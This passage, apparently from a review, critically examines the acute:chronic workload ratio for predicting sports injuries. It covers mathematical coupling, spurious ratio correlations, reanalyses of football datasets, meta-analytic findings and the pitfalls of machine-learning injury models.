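A higher uncoupled ratio always means a higher coupled ratio, so both versions rank player-weeks in the same order. Any statistic that depends only on order is therefore identical, including the c-statistic of a model that uses the ratio alone. A study that divides its player-weeks into five equal groups by rank will find the same injury rate in each group whichever version it uses. This holds as long as both versions use the same four weeks. An uncoupled chronic load built from the four weeks before the latest one adds a fifth week, which can change the order.

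Coupling affects any fixed threshold. *Wearable Devices and Digital Biomarkers for Optimizing Training Tolerances and Athlete Performance*, a case study of a college soccer team, reports both ratios for each playing position. In the sixth week, one group had an uncoupled ratio of 1.68 and a coupled ratio of 1.43. Only the uncoupled ratio is in Gabbett's danger zone, although both describe the same sessions.

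The sweet spot also depends on which ratio is used. A coupled range of 0.8 to 1.3 is equivalent to an uncoupled range of 0.75 to 1.44. If a developer copies 0.8 to 1.3 into software that calculates the uncoupled ratio, the software will limit athletes to a 30% increase over their recent average, although the original range allowed 44%. The founding studies provide no reason for the stricter limit.

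Effect sizes also depend on whether the ratio is coupled or uncoupled. Suppose that the odds of injury are four times as high at an uncoupled ratio of 3 as at 1. If the odds rise by the same factor with each unit, the odds ratio is 2 per unit. On the coupled scale, the same two weeks have ratios of 2 and 1, so the odds ratio is 4 per unit. A reader who compared the two odds ratios without knowing how each study had calculated the workload ratio would think that one study had found a much stronger effect.

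Studies of the workload ratio often do not say whether they used the coupled or uncoupled version. *Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports* (Ding, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of the ratio and injury. It lists three that reported using a coupled model and five that reported an uncoupled one, and two of these compared the versions in the same data. Because so many studies left this information out, the reviewers could not test whether coupling changes the association with injury.

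Mathematical coupling does not create a link between the ratio and injury where none exists. The spurious correlation of 0.5 in Lolli and colleagues' simulation is between acute and chronic load, and the simulation contains no injuries. If each of its 1,000 imaginary players had a 5% chance of injury however much he had run, about 5% of the players in every band of the ratio would be injured, whether the ratio was coupled or uncoupled.

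Coupling can distort the evidence on chronic load, though. Suppose that a heavy week makes injury more likely in that same week and that the three earlier weeks have no effect. The coupled chronic load includes the heavy week, so it will also correlate with injury, half as strongly as the acute load does. A researcher could easily conclude that a heavy month is dangerous when only the last week mattered. This bias makes high chronic loads look harmful, so it cannot explain why the rugby league players with high chronic loads had a lower risk at ordinary ratios. If anything, it would have made their advantage look smaller.

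### The replies

In *Is it all for naught?*, Windt and Gabbett (2018) accept that Lolli and colleagues are right about the spurious correlation and put it at about 0.50. The *British Journal of Sports Medicine* published both papers. Its editor responded online to Lolli and colleagues' *Mathematical coupling causes spurious correlation* under the heading "Agreed" and directed readers to Windt's discussion of the implications.

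Windt and Gabbett argue that mathematical coupling matters very little for coaches. Each version of the ratio can be converted into the other, so a coach may use either. According to *Acute:Chronic Workload Ratios?*, they argue that the two versions' values need different interpretations but lead to the same advice, which is to avoid large increases in load, especially for athletes whose chronic load is low. Windt and Gabbett also ask researchers to state exactly how they calculated the ratio.

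The conversion formula supports the first part of this reply. However, the advice to avoid large increases does not depend on either version of the ratio, and coaches were giving it before 2014. Coaches who use the ratio to set a numerical threshold for a "large" increase need to know which version the threshold applies to. For this reason, Wang and colleagues argue that letting each user choose a version will cause confusion, and they recommend the uncoupled version for everyone.

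They add that the uncoupled ratio is easier to plan with. A coach whose athlete has averaged 10 units a week can multiply 10 by a limit of 1.3 to get a maximum of 13 for next week. With the coupled ratio, next week's load is part of the average it is compared with, so the coach has to calculate (1.3 × 3 × 10) ÷ (4 − 1.3) to get 14.4.

Wang and colleagues are not quite right that uncoupling solves these problems without introducing new ones. When an athlete resumes training after three weeks off, the uncoupled chronic load is zero and the ratio is undefined, whereas the coupled ratio is still defined and equals 4. Athletes returning from injury, for whom Blanch and Gabbett drew their curve, are often in this position.

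Coyne, Nimphius and colleagues (2019), in *Does mathematical coupling matter to the acute to chronic workload ratio?*, examined the effect of coupling in the training records of 17 basketball players and 28 weightlifters of international standard who were preparing for qualifying tournaments for the 2016 Olympics. They calculated every load with both rolling and exponentially weighted averages. Acute load correlated with coupled chronic load at 0.55 to 0.76 and with uncoupled chronic load at 0.17 to 0.53. The coupled and uncoupled ratios correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.99, and the average differences between them were almost all trivial, at 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. They concluded that acute and chronic load are naturally correlated to some degree, and that there may be little risk of coupling causing spurious correlations in research on load and injury.

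Coyne and colleagues' numbers are close to what the arithmetic predicts. If any two of an athlete's weeks have the same real correlation, ρ, then the correlation between the latest week and the four-week average is √(1 + 3ρ) ÷ 2. When ρ is 0.1, the latest week has a correlation of 0.16 with the average of the other three weeks and 0.57 with the four-week average. When ρ is 0.4, the figures are 0.52 and 0.74. These values nearly span the two ranges that Coyne and colleagues reported. Weeks can therefore have a real correlation while the overlap still adds between 0.2 and 0.4 to the result. The conversion formula also predicts the close agreement between the two ratios, which would occur in any squad, whether or not the ratio was related to injury.

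A published reply, *A Comment on "Does Mathematical Coupling Matter to the Acute to Chronic Workload Ratio?"* (Lolli, Batterham and colleagues, 2020), argues that Coyne and colleagues committed pseudoreplication, treating repeated measurements of the same person as if they came from different people. Coyne and colleagues' graphs showed hundreds of points from fewer than 30 athletes in each sport. If one runner covers 18 to 22 km a week and another covers 58 to 62 km, with no pattern from week to week in either log, each runner's distance this week is unrelated to their distance last week. But plotting both logs on one graph produces an almost perfect correlation between successive weeks, because one runner always runs more than the other.

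Coaches use the ratio to judge a change in one athlete's training, so the correlation within each athlete is the relevant one. Lolli and colleagues ran Coyne's code on load data they had recently published. Their own analysis, which kept each player's data separate, had given a correlation of −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.44 to 0.37), which is indistinguishable from zero. Coyne's method gave 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19) because it pooled the players' data, which made the correlation appear small but positive and precisely estimated.

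The comment weakens Coyne and colleagues' evidence that an athlete's acute and chronic loads are naturally correlated, since differences between athletes may account for some of the correlation of 0.17 to 0.53. It does not establish that the real correlation is zero, because the interval from −0.44 to 0.37 includes moderate correlations in either direction. The comment also does not affect the conversion formula, which holds for every athlete in every week.

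Uncoupling the ratio is therefore easy and requires only new thresholds. However, the uncoupled ratio still divides acute load by chronic load, and the more serious criticism concerns that division. *A new statistical approach to training load and injury risk* proposes analysing acute and chronic load separately. Impellizzeri et al. (2021), in *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play*, go further and call for sport to disregard the ratio as a measure related to injury and to correct the international recommendations that rely on it.

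## What dividing by chronic load does to the numbers

Removing the overlap between acute and chronic load doesn't remove the problems caused by dividing one by the other. In 1897 the English statistician Karl Pearson warned that two ratios can correlate even when the quantities that go into them are unrelated.

### Ratios of unrelated quantities

Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* uses bones to explain the problem. In its example, a researcher measures three bones in each of many skeletons, shuffles all the measurements, and groups them in threes at random, so the lengths in a group are unrelated. The researcher then divides the first and second lengths in each group by the third. Across the groups, the two ratios will probably have a correlation close to 0.5, because a short third bone makes both ratios large and a long one makes both small. Pearson called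 this "spurious correlation".

Its size depends on how much each quantity varies relative to its average. If v is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean, then approximately

correlation = v₃² ÷ √((v₁² + v₃²) × (v₂² + v₃²))

This is 0.5 when all three quantities are equally variable and 0 when the third never varies.

A ratio also correlates with its own denominator. If acute load (A) and chronic load (C) are unrelated, similar algebra gives

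correlation of the ratio with chronic load = −v_C ÷ √(v_A² + v_C²)

An average of four independent weeks is half as variable as a single week, so the correlation between the ratio and chronic load is about −0.45. Athletes would therefore tend to have lower ratios after heavy months simply because the divisor is bigger.

In *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, Yule points out that absolute quantities can mislead as well as ratios. If two ratios are unrelated, multiplying both by the same third quantity creates a spurious correlation between the results. Which version misleads depends on whether the causes under study act on the ratios or on the absolute quantities. An engineer is right to divide the force on a rope by its cross-sectional area, because the rope breaks when the force per square millimetre is too high. Dividing this week's training by last month's is right if an athlete's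 tissues tolerate load in proportion to what they have recently done, which is a biological claim that cannot be settled by algebra.

### Does acute load rise with chronic load?

Researchers often divide one quantity by another to adjust for it, as when they divide a person's oxygen use by body weight. The adjustment works only if the first quantity rises in proportion to the second. Lolli, Batterham and colleagues, in *The acute-to-chronic workload ratio*, checked whether this holds for training load, using the running distances of 24 Premier League players over 38 weeks of a season. They calculated chronic load separately from acute load, so there was no overlap. They fitted a curve of the form

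acute load = a × (chronic load)^b

The two loads are proportional if b is 1, which makes division appropriate, and unrelated if b is 0. The estimate was about 0.06, so a player whose chronic load doubled would be expected to run only about 4% further in the latest week.

Lolli and colleagues also compared twelve models of the relationship between acute and chronic load using Akaike's information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Three of the models, like the ratio, treated acute load as a fixed multiple of chronic load. The best of these three was 130 points behind the best model overall, and a gap of 14 is enough to conclude that a model has "no empirical support". A straight line that did not have to pass through zero was only about 1 point behind the best model.

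A player who runs 25 km in a week has a ratio of 0.83 if he averaged 30 km a week over the previous month and 1.25 if he averaged 20 km. The ratio and chronic load had a within-player correlation of −0.50 (95% confidence interval −0.71 to −0.18), close to the −0.45 expected from arithmetic alone. Lolli and colleagues call this a bias and suggest that acute load alone may be a useful predictor that needs no adjustment.

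The paper's data show that the ratio is a poor way to remove the influence of chronic load, since there was hardly any influence to remove. But the ratio's promoters want to compare the two loads, and a comparison can matter even when the quantities are uncorrelated. A driver needs to know whether a truck is taller than the next bridge, though the two heights are uncorrelated. The paper includes no injury data, so it can't show whether injury depends on such a comparison.

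### The Serie A reanalysis

Impellizzeri, Woodcock and colleagues (2020), in *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play in the Acute to Chronic Workload*, reanalysed a dataset in which an earlier study had found a link between the ratio and injury. The data covered 34 players on one team in Serie A, Italy's top football league, over three seasons, with load measured as session-RPE. After dropping 36 player-weeks with missing data, the researchers had 1,919 player-weeks and 70 non-contact injuries that caused players to miss time. They used the same statistical method as the earlier study, a logistic regression that accounts for repeated measurements of the same player.

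Then they replaced the players' chronic loads with invented ones. They reasoned that if chronic load measures how well prepared a player is, replacing it with a meaningless number should give very different results. They divided every acute load by the same fixed value, such as 1,510 points, the average chronic load of the whole sample. They also divided by random numbers, which is like dividing one player's weekly load by the chronic load of a randomly chosen teammate.

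| Divisor | Odds ratio for injury per unit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own four-week average | 2.45 | 1.28–4.71 (95% interval) |
| 500 for everyone | 1.25 | 1.03–1.52 (95% interval) |
| 1,510 for everyone | 1.95 | 1.08–3.52 (95% interval) |
| 2,500 for everyone | 3.02 | 1.13–8.03 (95% interval) |
| Random, as variable as real chronic load | 1.53 on average | 1.16–2.07 (25 sets) |
| Random, half as variable | 1.89 on average | 1.4–2.7 (20 sets) |

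(The paper's abstract gives the lower limit for 1,510 as 1.18, apparently a misprint.)

The odds ratio of 1.95 was calculated without any information about what players did before the latest week, so it is not strong evidence that the workload ratio predicts injury. Impellizzeri and colleagues concluded that chronic load adds nothing and that dividing by it inflates the apparent effect of acute load.

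### Rescaling, shrinkage and reclassification

Most of the inflation in the odds ratio comes from a change of units. One unit of acute load is a single session-RPE point, about a minute of strolling, and each extra point multiplies the odds of injury by about 1.00044. Dividing by 1,510 makes one unit equal to 1,510 points, roughly an extra week of training, so the odds ratio becomes 1.00044 raised to the power of 1,510, or 1.95. The p-value is 0.027 whichever fixed number the researchers divide by.

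Few players' ratios ever change by that much. Half of all player-weeks had a ratio between 0.87 and 1.17, and moving from the bottom of this range to the top multiplies the odds of injury by about 1.31. The equivalent increase in acute load, from 1,261 to 1,851 points, multiplies them by about 1.30.

Dividing by a player's own chronic load also shrinks the spread of the numbers, because players with high acute loads tend to have high chronic loads. If one player has an acute load of 2,000 and a chronic load of 1,750, and another has 1,000 and 1,270, dividing both acute loads by 1,510 gives 1.32 and 0.66. Dividing each by the player's own chronic load gives 1.14 and 0.79. In the Serie A data, the standard deviation was 0.293 for acute load divided by 1,510 and 0.270 for the ratio. With a smaller spread, one unit is a bigger step relative to the differences between players, so the odds ratio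 per unit rises even if the predictor is no better at separating injured from uninjured players.

A fairer comparison uses the effect of one standard deviation, which does not depend on units:

| Predictor | Standard deviation | Odds ratio per unit | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute load | 442 points | 1.0004 | 1.22 (1.02–1.45) |
| Acute load ÷ 1,510 | 0.293 | 1.95 | 1.22 (1.02–1.45) |
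| Workload ratio | 0.270 | 2.45 | 1.27 (1.07–1.52) |

The average risk of injury was 3.6% a week. It would be about 4.4% for a player one standard deviation above average in acute load, and about 4.6% for a player one standard deviation above average in the ratio. The ratio's smaller spread alone would have raised the odds ratio per unit from 1.95 to about 2.06. The rest of the rise to 2.45 reflects a slightly stronger association, which may be due to chance. Ratios with a two-week or three-week chronic load did slightly better, with an odds ratio of about 1.33 per standard deviation.

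Division also changes which weeks count as heavy. Impellizzeri and colleagues sorted the player-weeks into four equal groups by acute load and into four bands by the ratio. Among players with a chronic load below the median, 226 of the 400 player-weeks in the lightest acute-load group (57%) moved up at least one band on the ratio. A week of 1,200 points is light for this squad, but it gives a ratio of 1.33 for a player who has averaged 900. Among players with a high chronic load, only 72 of the 387 player-weeks in the heaviest acute-load group reached the top band of the ratio.

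Calling this reclassification artificial assumes the conclusion. The ratio is meant to move weeks between groups, because its promoters believe that a week at 1,200 points is riskier after a month at 900 than after a month at 1,500. The reclassification should be judged by whether the weeks that moved up had more injuries. For players with a low chronic load, the top band contained 210 player-weeks and 12 injuries. The 90 of those weeks that were also in the heaviest group by acute load had no injuries, so all 12 came from the 120 weeks that the ratio had moved up. That favours the ratio, although 12 injuries are too few to support much of a conclusion.

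Some of the reshuffling also comes from how the bands were drawn. The paper describes the ratio bands as quarters of the data, but the lowest holds 285 player-weeks and the highest 282, while a quarter would be 480. Even if the ratio had ranked every week exactly as acute load did, 195 of the lightest weeks would have moved up a band. The paper's cutoffs also cannot be right. It gives 1.17 as the start of the top band, but two weeks in lower bands have an acute load above 1,852 and a chronic load below 1,523, which makes their ratio more than 1.21.

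### How well the ratio predicts injury

In the Serie A data, the ratio had a c-statistic of 0.574 and acute load alone had 0.544, both not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. These figures overstate how well the models predict, because the researchers tested each model on the same data they had fitted it to.

They also compared Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened. A model that gave every player a 3.6% risk every week scored 0.035, and so did the model with the ratio. For the weeks that led to injuries, the ratio model's average predicted risk was 3.9%.

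A coach who used the ratio as an alarm would do little better. An injury followed 14 of the 282 weeks in the top band (5.0%), compared with 56 of the 1,637 other weeks (3.4%). With so few injuries, a gap that size could easily arise by chance. Even if the gap is real, the coach would rest players 268 times when no injury would have followed, and 80% of the injuries would still follow weeks without an alarm.

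Acute load is not a good alternative predictor. Impellizzeri and colleagues say that neither measure is useful for predicting injury, and they warn against making acute load the new key metric. Carbone, Sampietro and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Relationship between Acute and Chronic Workload a Valid Predictive Injury*, found clearer differences between injured and uninjured players on both measures, but they studied only 35 players from the Argentine first division.

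### Has anyone disproved the theory?

Impellizzeri and colleagues go further than calling the ratio a weak predictor, writing that their results "disprove the etiological theory behind this ratio". That theory holds that a high chronic load prepares athletes for hard weeks and a low one leaves them vulnerable to injury, and their evidence does not disprove it.

Dividing by invented numbers is a weaker test of the theory than it seems, because every version of the calculation keeps the real acute load as the numerator. If the theory were true, a heavy week would still be riskier on average than a light one, so acute load divided by 1,510 would still correlate with injury. A better test is whether the real chronic load does better than an irrelevant number. None of the 25 random sets that matched its mean and spread produced an odds ratio as high as 2.45, and random division weakened the association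 to roughly 1.17 per standard deviation, against 1.27 for the real ratio. Some of this advantage comes from the overlap, since a chronic load that includes the latest week adds less noise than a random number does. Acute load alone gave 1.22, and the real ratio's lead over it is well within the margin of error.

One of the paper's other models is a more direct test. It uses the logarithms of acute and chronic load as two separate predictors. Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference,

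log (A ÷ C) = log A − log C

an effect that worked purely through the ratio would give the two loads coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. If only acute load mattered, the coefficient for chronic load would be zero. The estimates were 1.16 for acute load (p = 0.002) and −1.01 for chronic load (p = 0.19). This is almost exactly the pattern that a true ratio effect would give. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling acute load multiplied the odds of injury by about 2.2, and doubling chronic load halved them. But the standard error for chronic load was 0.78, so its true coefficient could easily be zero. With 70 injuries, the data cannot tell the two explanations apart.

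The results for players with high and low chronic loads are just as uncertain. Among players below the median chronic load, the odds ratio was 3.58 for the workload ratio and 2.90 for acute load divided by 1,510. Above the median, it was 1.41 and 1.37. The researchers take the similar results from the real and fixed divisors as proof that chronic load protects nobody. But rescaling cannot explain why acute load mattered more in the low-chronic-load group, because they divided by 1,510 in both groups. Gabbett's theory predicts that heavy weeks have a stronger effect on players with a low chronic load, though the difference between 2.90 and 1.37 could be due to chance (p is about 0.2).

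In another model, the effect of the gap between acute and chronic load depended on the size of the chronic load (p = 0.003). Impellizzeri and colleagues dismiss interactions of this kind because the odds ratio is 1.000. But the unit is one point of load multiplied by another, so the odds ratio would be close to 1 even if the interaction were strong, and their own argument about rescaling applies here. Because they fitted so many models, one p-value of 0.003 is not strong evidence for the interaction, but it is hard to reconcile with a disproof.

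Their case against using the ratio is much stronger than their case against the theory. Anyone who wants a team to act on a number should show that it helps, and the ratio barely improves on guessing in these data.

### Awkward denominators

The ratio becomes very large when the chronic load is close to zero. An athlete who did 50 points a week while recovering from flu and then does 500 has an uncoupled ratio of 10, and at a chronic load of zero the ratio is undefined. When Impellizzeri and colleagues ran a larger simulation with random chronic loads, they had to discard the highest and lowest 10% of the results, because a few extreme values shifted the average more than tenfold.

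Wang and colleagues describe a different problem for athletes who taper, or cut their training before a race to recover. A runner who covers 60, 40 and 20 km in the three weeks before race week, then 52 km in race week including the marathon, has an uncoupled chronic load of 40 km and a ratio of 1.3. If the runner had kept training at 60 km a week until race week, the ratio would be 0.87. The ratio is therefore higher for the runner who tapered, although tapering is meant to reduce fatigue.

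The ratio also doesn't reflect how an athlete spread the work. Wang and colleagues reproduce an example in which three athletes with very different daily schedules all have an acute load of 50, a chronic load of 35 and a ratio of 1.43. Exponential weighting addresses this, but it needs a starting value. With the usual settings, after 28 days the starting value still has 1.9 times as much weight in the chronic load as the most recent day. When Wang and colleagues gave the same training log two different starting values, the ratios took about 50 days to converge. A runner with a new watch could therefore get misleading ratios for about the first seven weeks.

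Sorting ratios into bands before analysing them causes some of the trouble. Wang and colleagues say that a study needs about five injuries in each band to avoid bias. If it also adjusts for age and sex, it needs about five in every combination, such as women aged 20 to 25 with a low ratio. In their reading, the rise in risk on the sweet spot curve comes entirely from the points at a ratio of 2.0, and without those points there is no visible relationship between the ratio and injury. They recommend fitting a smooth curve to the exact ratios and choosing bands afterwards.

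In 2019 they still called the ratio a promising concept, but by the time a journal published their review in 2020, they had concluded that its problems should discourage people from using it.

### Models that keep the two loads separate

Wang and colleagues also proposed putting acute and chronic load into a model as separate predictors and estimating the effect of each from the data. The ratio is then a special case in which the two effects cancel when both loads rise by the same percentage. A chronic load of zero causes no difficulty because the model never divides by it.

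In *A new statistical approach to training load and injury risk*, Lena Kristin Bache-Mathiesen and colleagues analyzed eight seasons of data on 1,465 players and 1,977 injuries in Qatar's top football league. Their simplest model included total minutes of activity in the current week and average daily minutes over the previous three weeks as separate terms. Each extra minute in the current week multiplied the odds of injury by 0.995, and each extra daily minute in the earlier weeks multiplied them by 1.016. Taken literally, this means that training more in the current week lowers the risk of injury, while having trained more in the previous three weeks raises it, the reverse of what the ratio's promoters say. A player who had averaged 150 minutes a day had a 5% risk if he trained for 20 minutes in the current week and a 1% risk if he trained for 300.

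The likely explanation is that injured players stop training. Wang and colleagues give the example of two athletes with the same chronic load. One plans two hours a day, gets hurt on Tuesday, and finishes the week with four hours. The other plans one hour a day, stays healthy, and finishes with seven. The injured athlete was training twice as much each day but has the lower acute load. This bias can also make low ratios look dangerous, which may be why the sweet spot curve rises on the left. Separating the two loads does not remove it. A researcher could instead compare the athletes on Tuesday, when they had done four hours and two hours, or use each athlete's planned training.

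In their main analysis, Bache-Mathiesen and colleagues defined acute load as the current day only and chronic load as the 27 days before it. Their method estimated how the effect of past training changes with its amount and how long ago it took place. They also let the effect of acute load vary with chronic load, and repeated the analysis on 81 elite Norwegian players under 19. In both groups, injury risk was lowest at a medium chronic load, higher at a high one, and higher still at a low one. In Qatar it was highest for players who had done nothing for four weeks, a group that no uncoupled ratio can include. An hour of activity the day before raised the odds of injury by about 10%, while an hour three weeks earlier raised them by about 2%.

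These results support the idea that the same day's work is riskier after some training histories than after others, but they do not give a safe limit. In the model, risk still fell with every extra minute on the day itself, because injured players leave the field early. The researchers could not calculate confidence intervals for the curves comparing low, medium and high chronic loads, and the Norwegian data were too sparse to estimate some parts of the model. When the researchers replaced the flexible method with an exponentially weighted average, the link between chronic load and injury disappeared.

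It is also unclear which past weeks of activity protect an athlete. Wang (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between changes in physical activity levels and injury risk*, used a similarly flexible method on records of 1,667 Danish schoolchildren. Activity from ten or more weeks earlier was associated with a lower risk of injury, and activity from two to nine weeks earlier with a higher one. These findings may not apply to professional footballers, and the study measured associations, not effects. But the usual chronic load covers only the last three or four weeks, so for these children it would consist mostly of activity linked to more injuries. Dividing by it would have counted that activity as protective.

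## Association, prediction and cause

Footballers who wear a knee brace probably injure their knees more often than those who don't, because many of them started wearing it after an earlier injury. A physiotherapist could use braces to help predict who will get hurt next, but taking them away would not protect anyone. A cause can also be a poor predictor. Sprinting can tear a hamstring, for example, but very few sprints do.

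People claim that the workload ratio is associated with injury, that it predicts who will get injured, and that coaches can prevent injuries by controlling it. The arithmetic of the ratio can cast doubt on these claims, but settling them requires injury records and, for the claim about prevention, an experiment.

### The pooled association

Ding and colleagues searched for research published up to October 2024 and reviewed 41 studies of the ratio in team sports. They could pool the results of only 16, with 797 athletes. Of the other 25, 17 lacked the numbers needed for pooling and eight measured incompatible outcomes.

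The studies expressed their effects in different forms, so the reviewers converted each one to Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations. Higher ratios went with more injuries, at a pooled g of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.54). The usual conversion back to an odds ratio is

odds ratio = e^(1.81 × g)

so a g of 0.35 is an odds ratio of about 1.9, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7. For an athlete whose usual risk is 4% a week, that would mean about 7%. Ding and colleagues warn that no single change in risk follows from the average, because the studies started from different baseline risks and compared different ranges of the ratio.

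The results also vary widely around the average. The reviewers report an I² of 95.8%, so chance in sampling athletes explains very little of the variation between results. From their estimates, the standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.42. If those effects follow a bell curve, most lie between −0.5 and 1.2, and about one in five is negative, meaning fewer injuries at higher ratios.

Removing any single study left the pooled g between 0.33 and 0.37. Standard checks found no publication bias, but they can easily miss it with so few studies. The most common weakness in the 41 studies was poor control of confounding factors. Ding and colleagues registered their protocol in August 2025, ten months after their search ended, so registration could not stop them from choosing methods after they had found the studies. They excluded individual sports and recreational athletes, which leaves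 out people like the runners in the Garmin cohort covered in the next section.

The length of the chronic window made almost no difference to the pooled g, which was 0.35 with two or three weeks and 0.34 with four. If the chronic load measures how well an athlete has prepared, one might expect some windows to measure it better than others. Perhaps the association comes mostly from the acute load, which is the same in all three versions, as in the Serie A data, where Impellizzeri et al. found an association even with invented chronic loads. But each comparison rests on few studies, so real differences could have gone unnoticed.

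### Contact injuries

Injury type was the only factor that significantly changed the association, but the result fits poorly with the theory behind the ratio. The pooled g was 0.55 for non-contact injuries (0.33 to 0.78) and 0.54 for contact injuries (0.40 to 0.67). A lack of preparation could explain a hamstring tear in a sprint, but a leg broken in a tackle depends much more on the opponent, so the ratio should have a weaker association with contact injuries.

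A similar association for contact and non-contact injuries suggests that something else rises along with the ratio, such as time spent in matches. A player who has just won a regular place in the team will have a high ratio and face more tackles. *The Association Between Training Load and Injury Risk in Elite Youth Soccer* (Verstappen, van Rijn and colleagues, 2021) covers a study of 32 English academy players in which a very high ratio for distance was associated with about five times the risk of a contact injury. A defender of the theory could say that tired players react late and get caught in tackles, or that a strained ligament gives way under a lighter blow. Both explanations are plausible, but it would be a coincidence if they made the two associations similar.

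For time-loss injuries, the pooled g was only 0.01 (−0.34 to 0.37). Ding and colleagues suggest that this category mixes injuries with different causes, which dilutes the association. Mixing cannot be the whole explanation, because if contact and non-contact injuries each have a g of about 0.55, a mixture of the two should as well. The categories also overlap, since a hamstring strain that keeps a player out for two weeks is both a non-contact and a time-loss injury. The results probably differ because each category includes different studies. The time-loss result still matters to coaches, because these are the injuries that make players unavailable.

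Verstappen and colleagues found five studies covering 270 elite youth soccer players and concluded that there was moderate evidence of no association between the four-week ratio and injury. On their scale, two low-quality studies that agree count as moderate evidence. They also counted non-significant results as findings of no association, though studies of 22 to 122 players could easily miss a modest association.

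### How many analyses one dataset allows

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers analyse their data. *A Cherry, Ripe for Picking* (2021), by Torstein Dalen-Lorentsen and colleagues, shows how much these choices matter. The researchers collected daily reports from 86 elite youth footballers for 105 days and recorded 196 health problems. They then analysed the same records in 108 ways, varying the length of the chronic window, the type of average, whether the ratio was coupled, how they sorted ratios into low, medium and high, which of these groups they compared, and which health problems they counted.

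Only 23 of the 108 analyses (21%) found a significant association, so a researcher who ran only one could honestly have reported either result. The share was 44% with exponentially weighted averages, which is consistent with 16 of 36 analyses for that method and 7 of 72 for rolling averages. If the ratio had no relation to health problems, about five of the 108 would be significant on average, so the 23 may reflect a real association. But the analyses reuse the same 196 problems, so one chance pattern in the data could produce many significant results.

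At the usual 5% significance level, about five in every 100 studies of a useless predictor should give a false positive. *Training Load and Its Role in Injury Prevention, Part 2* (2020) describes a simulation in which Carey and colleagues generated 100 datasets with no relation between load and injury. Three ways of sorting load into bands each gave false positives in 16 to 21 of the datasets, and at least one of the three did so in 42. Researchers who could also choose which band to use as the baseline almost doubled their risk of a false positive.

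Carey and colleagues had earlier tried 336 combinations of settings to find the best windows. The best acute and chronic windows were 3 and 21 days for moderate-speed running, but 6 and 24 days for total distance. The difference has no obvious physiological explanation. Researchers also disagree about whether the acute load should include the days just before an injury. *Training Load and Its Role in Injury Prevention, Part 2* applies four published methods to the same training log and gets acute loads from 1,340 to 3,450 units.

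The way the ratio is calculated can also change which injuries fall in the sweet spot. Sedeaud, De Larochelambert and colleagues (2020), in *Does an Optimal Relationship Between Injury Risk and Workload ... Really Exist?*, followed 24 young women in French national soccer squads through a season with 66 injuries. They calculated the ratio using rolling averages, exponential weighting, and REDI, a newer weighted average that skips days with missing data. Rolling averages gave a ratio for only 57 of the injuries.

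| Ratio | Rolling average | Exponential weighting | REDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 15 | 27 | 25 |
| 0.8 to 1.3 | 14 | 17 | 21 |
| 1.3 to 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Above 1.5 | 23 | 18 | 12 |

With rolling averages, 40% of the injuries fell in the danger zone above 1.5, but with REDI only 18% did. These counts do not measure risk, because they depend on how much time the players spent in each zone. The same problem affects the study's finding that ten of twelve injuries to French pentathletes happened in the sweet spot. Chance would produce that result if the pentathletes spent about 83% of their days there. Sedeaud and colleagues also divided the days lost to injury by the days spent in each zone. For the soccer players, this rate was somewhat higher above 1.5 than in the sweet spot with all three methods. It was no higher below 0.8 than in the sweet spot, so the left side of the famous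 curve did not appear.

Other researchers have variously found that risk rises steadily with the ratio, falls steadily, or peaks in the middle. According to *Training Load and Its Role in Injury Prevention, Part 2*, critics of the sweet spot curve asked for its retraction. The errors they identified were real, but the request failed because Blanch and Gabbett had presented the curve as illustrative.

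### Why a real association can predict poorly

A pooled g of 0.35 implies that the ratio predicts injury only weakly. If the ratios of injured and uninjured athletes form two bell curves with centres 0.35 standard deviations apart, the curves overlap so much that the c-statistic is only about 0.60, close to the 0.574 in the Serie A data.

Maurizio Fanchini and colleagues distinguished association from prediction in the title of a 2018 paper, which states that "despite association" the ratio does not predict non-contact injury in elite footballers. They found a higher risk at ratios above 1.26 than below 0.78. That comparison leaves out the ratios in between, where most players are most of the time. Alan McCall and colleagues followed five elite European clubs for a season and also found associations that were of little use for prediction.

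In Carbone and colleagues' study of Argentine players, those in the top quarter of ratios (above 1.15) had about a 7% chance of injury, with an interval from 4% to 11%. When the researchers replaced the chronic load with a random number, the top quarter had a 6% chance. A coach who rested every player in the top quarter would therefore rest about 13 players who would have stayed healthy for each one who would have been injured, and would do almost as well using the random number.

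### Machine-learning models

Perhaps the ratio would predict better as one input among many. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed machine-learning models of injury in football, and five of the studies they covered reported an AUC (c-statistic):

| Players | Injuries | Type of injury | AUC | Injuries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 21 | Non-contact | 0.76 | 80% |
| 96 | 18 | Hamstring strain | 0.84 | 78% |
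| 132 | 32 | Lower-leg muscle | 0.75 | 66% |
| 400 | 99 | Non-contact lower-leg | 0.66 | 56% |
| 40 | 142 | Non-contact | 0.92 and 0.97 | 95% and 97% |

The study with the most players had the lowest score, which may be because small studies can make a model look more accurate than it is. The hamstring study had 229 candidate variables for 18 strains. If none of the variables were related to hamstring strains, about 11 would still pass a 5% significance test. An algorithm can combine such chance associations into a model that fits past data very well but fails to predict injuries the next season, a failure called overfitting. A small number of injuries also makes the score imprecise. The model detected 14 of the 18 strains, or 78%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 91%.

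To guard against overfitting, developers train the model on perhaps 70% or 80% of the records and score it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held back each time. Neither method works if information about the held-back records reaches the model during training, which is called data leakage.

Training data can easily leak into the test set when records cover overlapping periods. In the Polish club's data that Piłka and colleagues used, each record holds a player's load for the current training cycle and the three before it, so records from consecutive cycles share three of their four load figures. If a developer shuffled these records before splitting them, the model could train on cycles 9 and 11 and then be tested on cycle 10, having already seen nearly all of its contents. It could score well by recognizing a player's month. Testing on later months or entirely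 different players avoids this.

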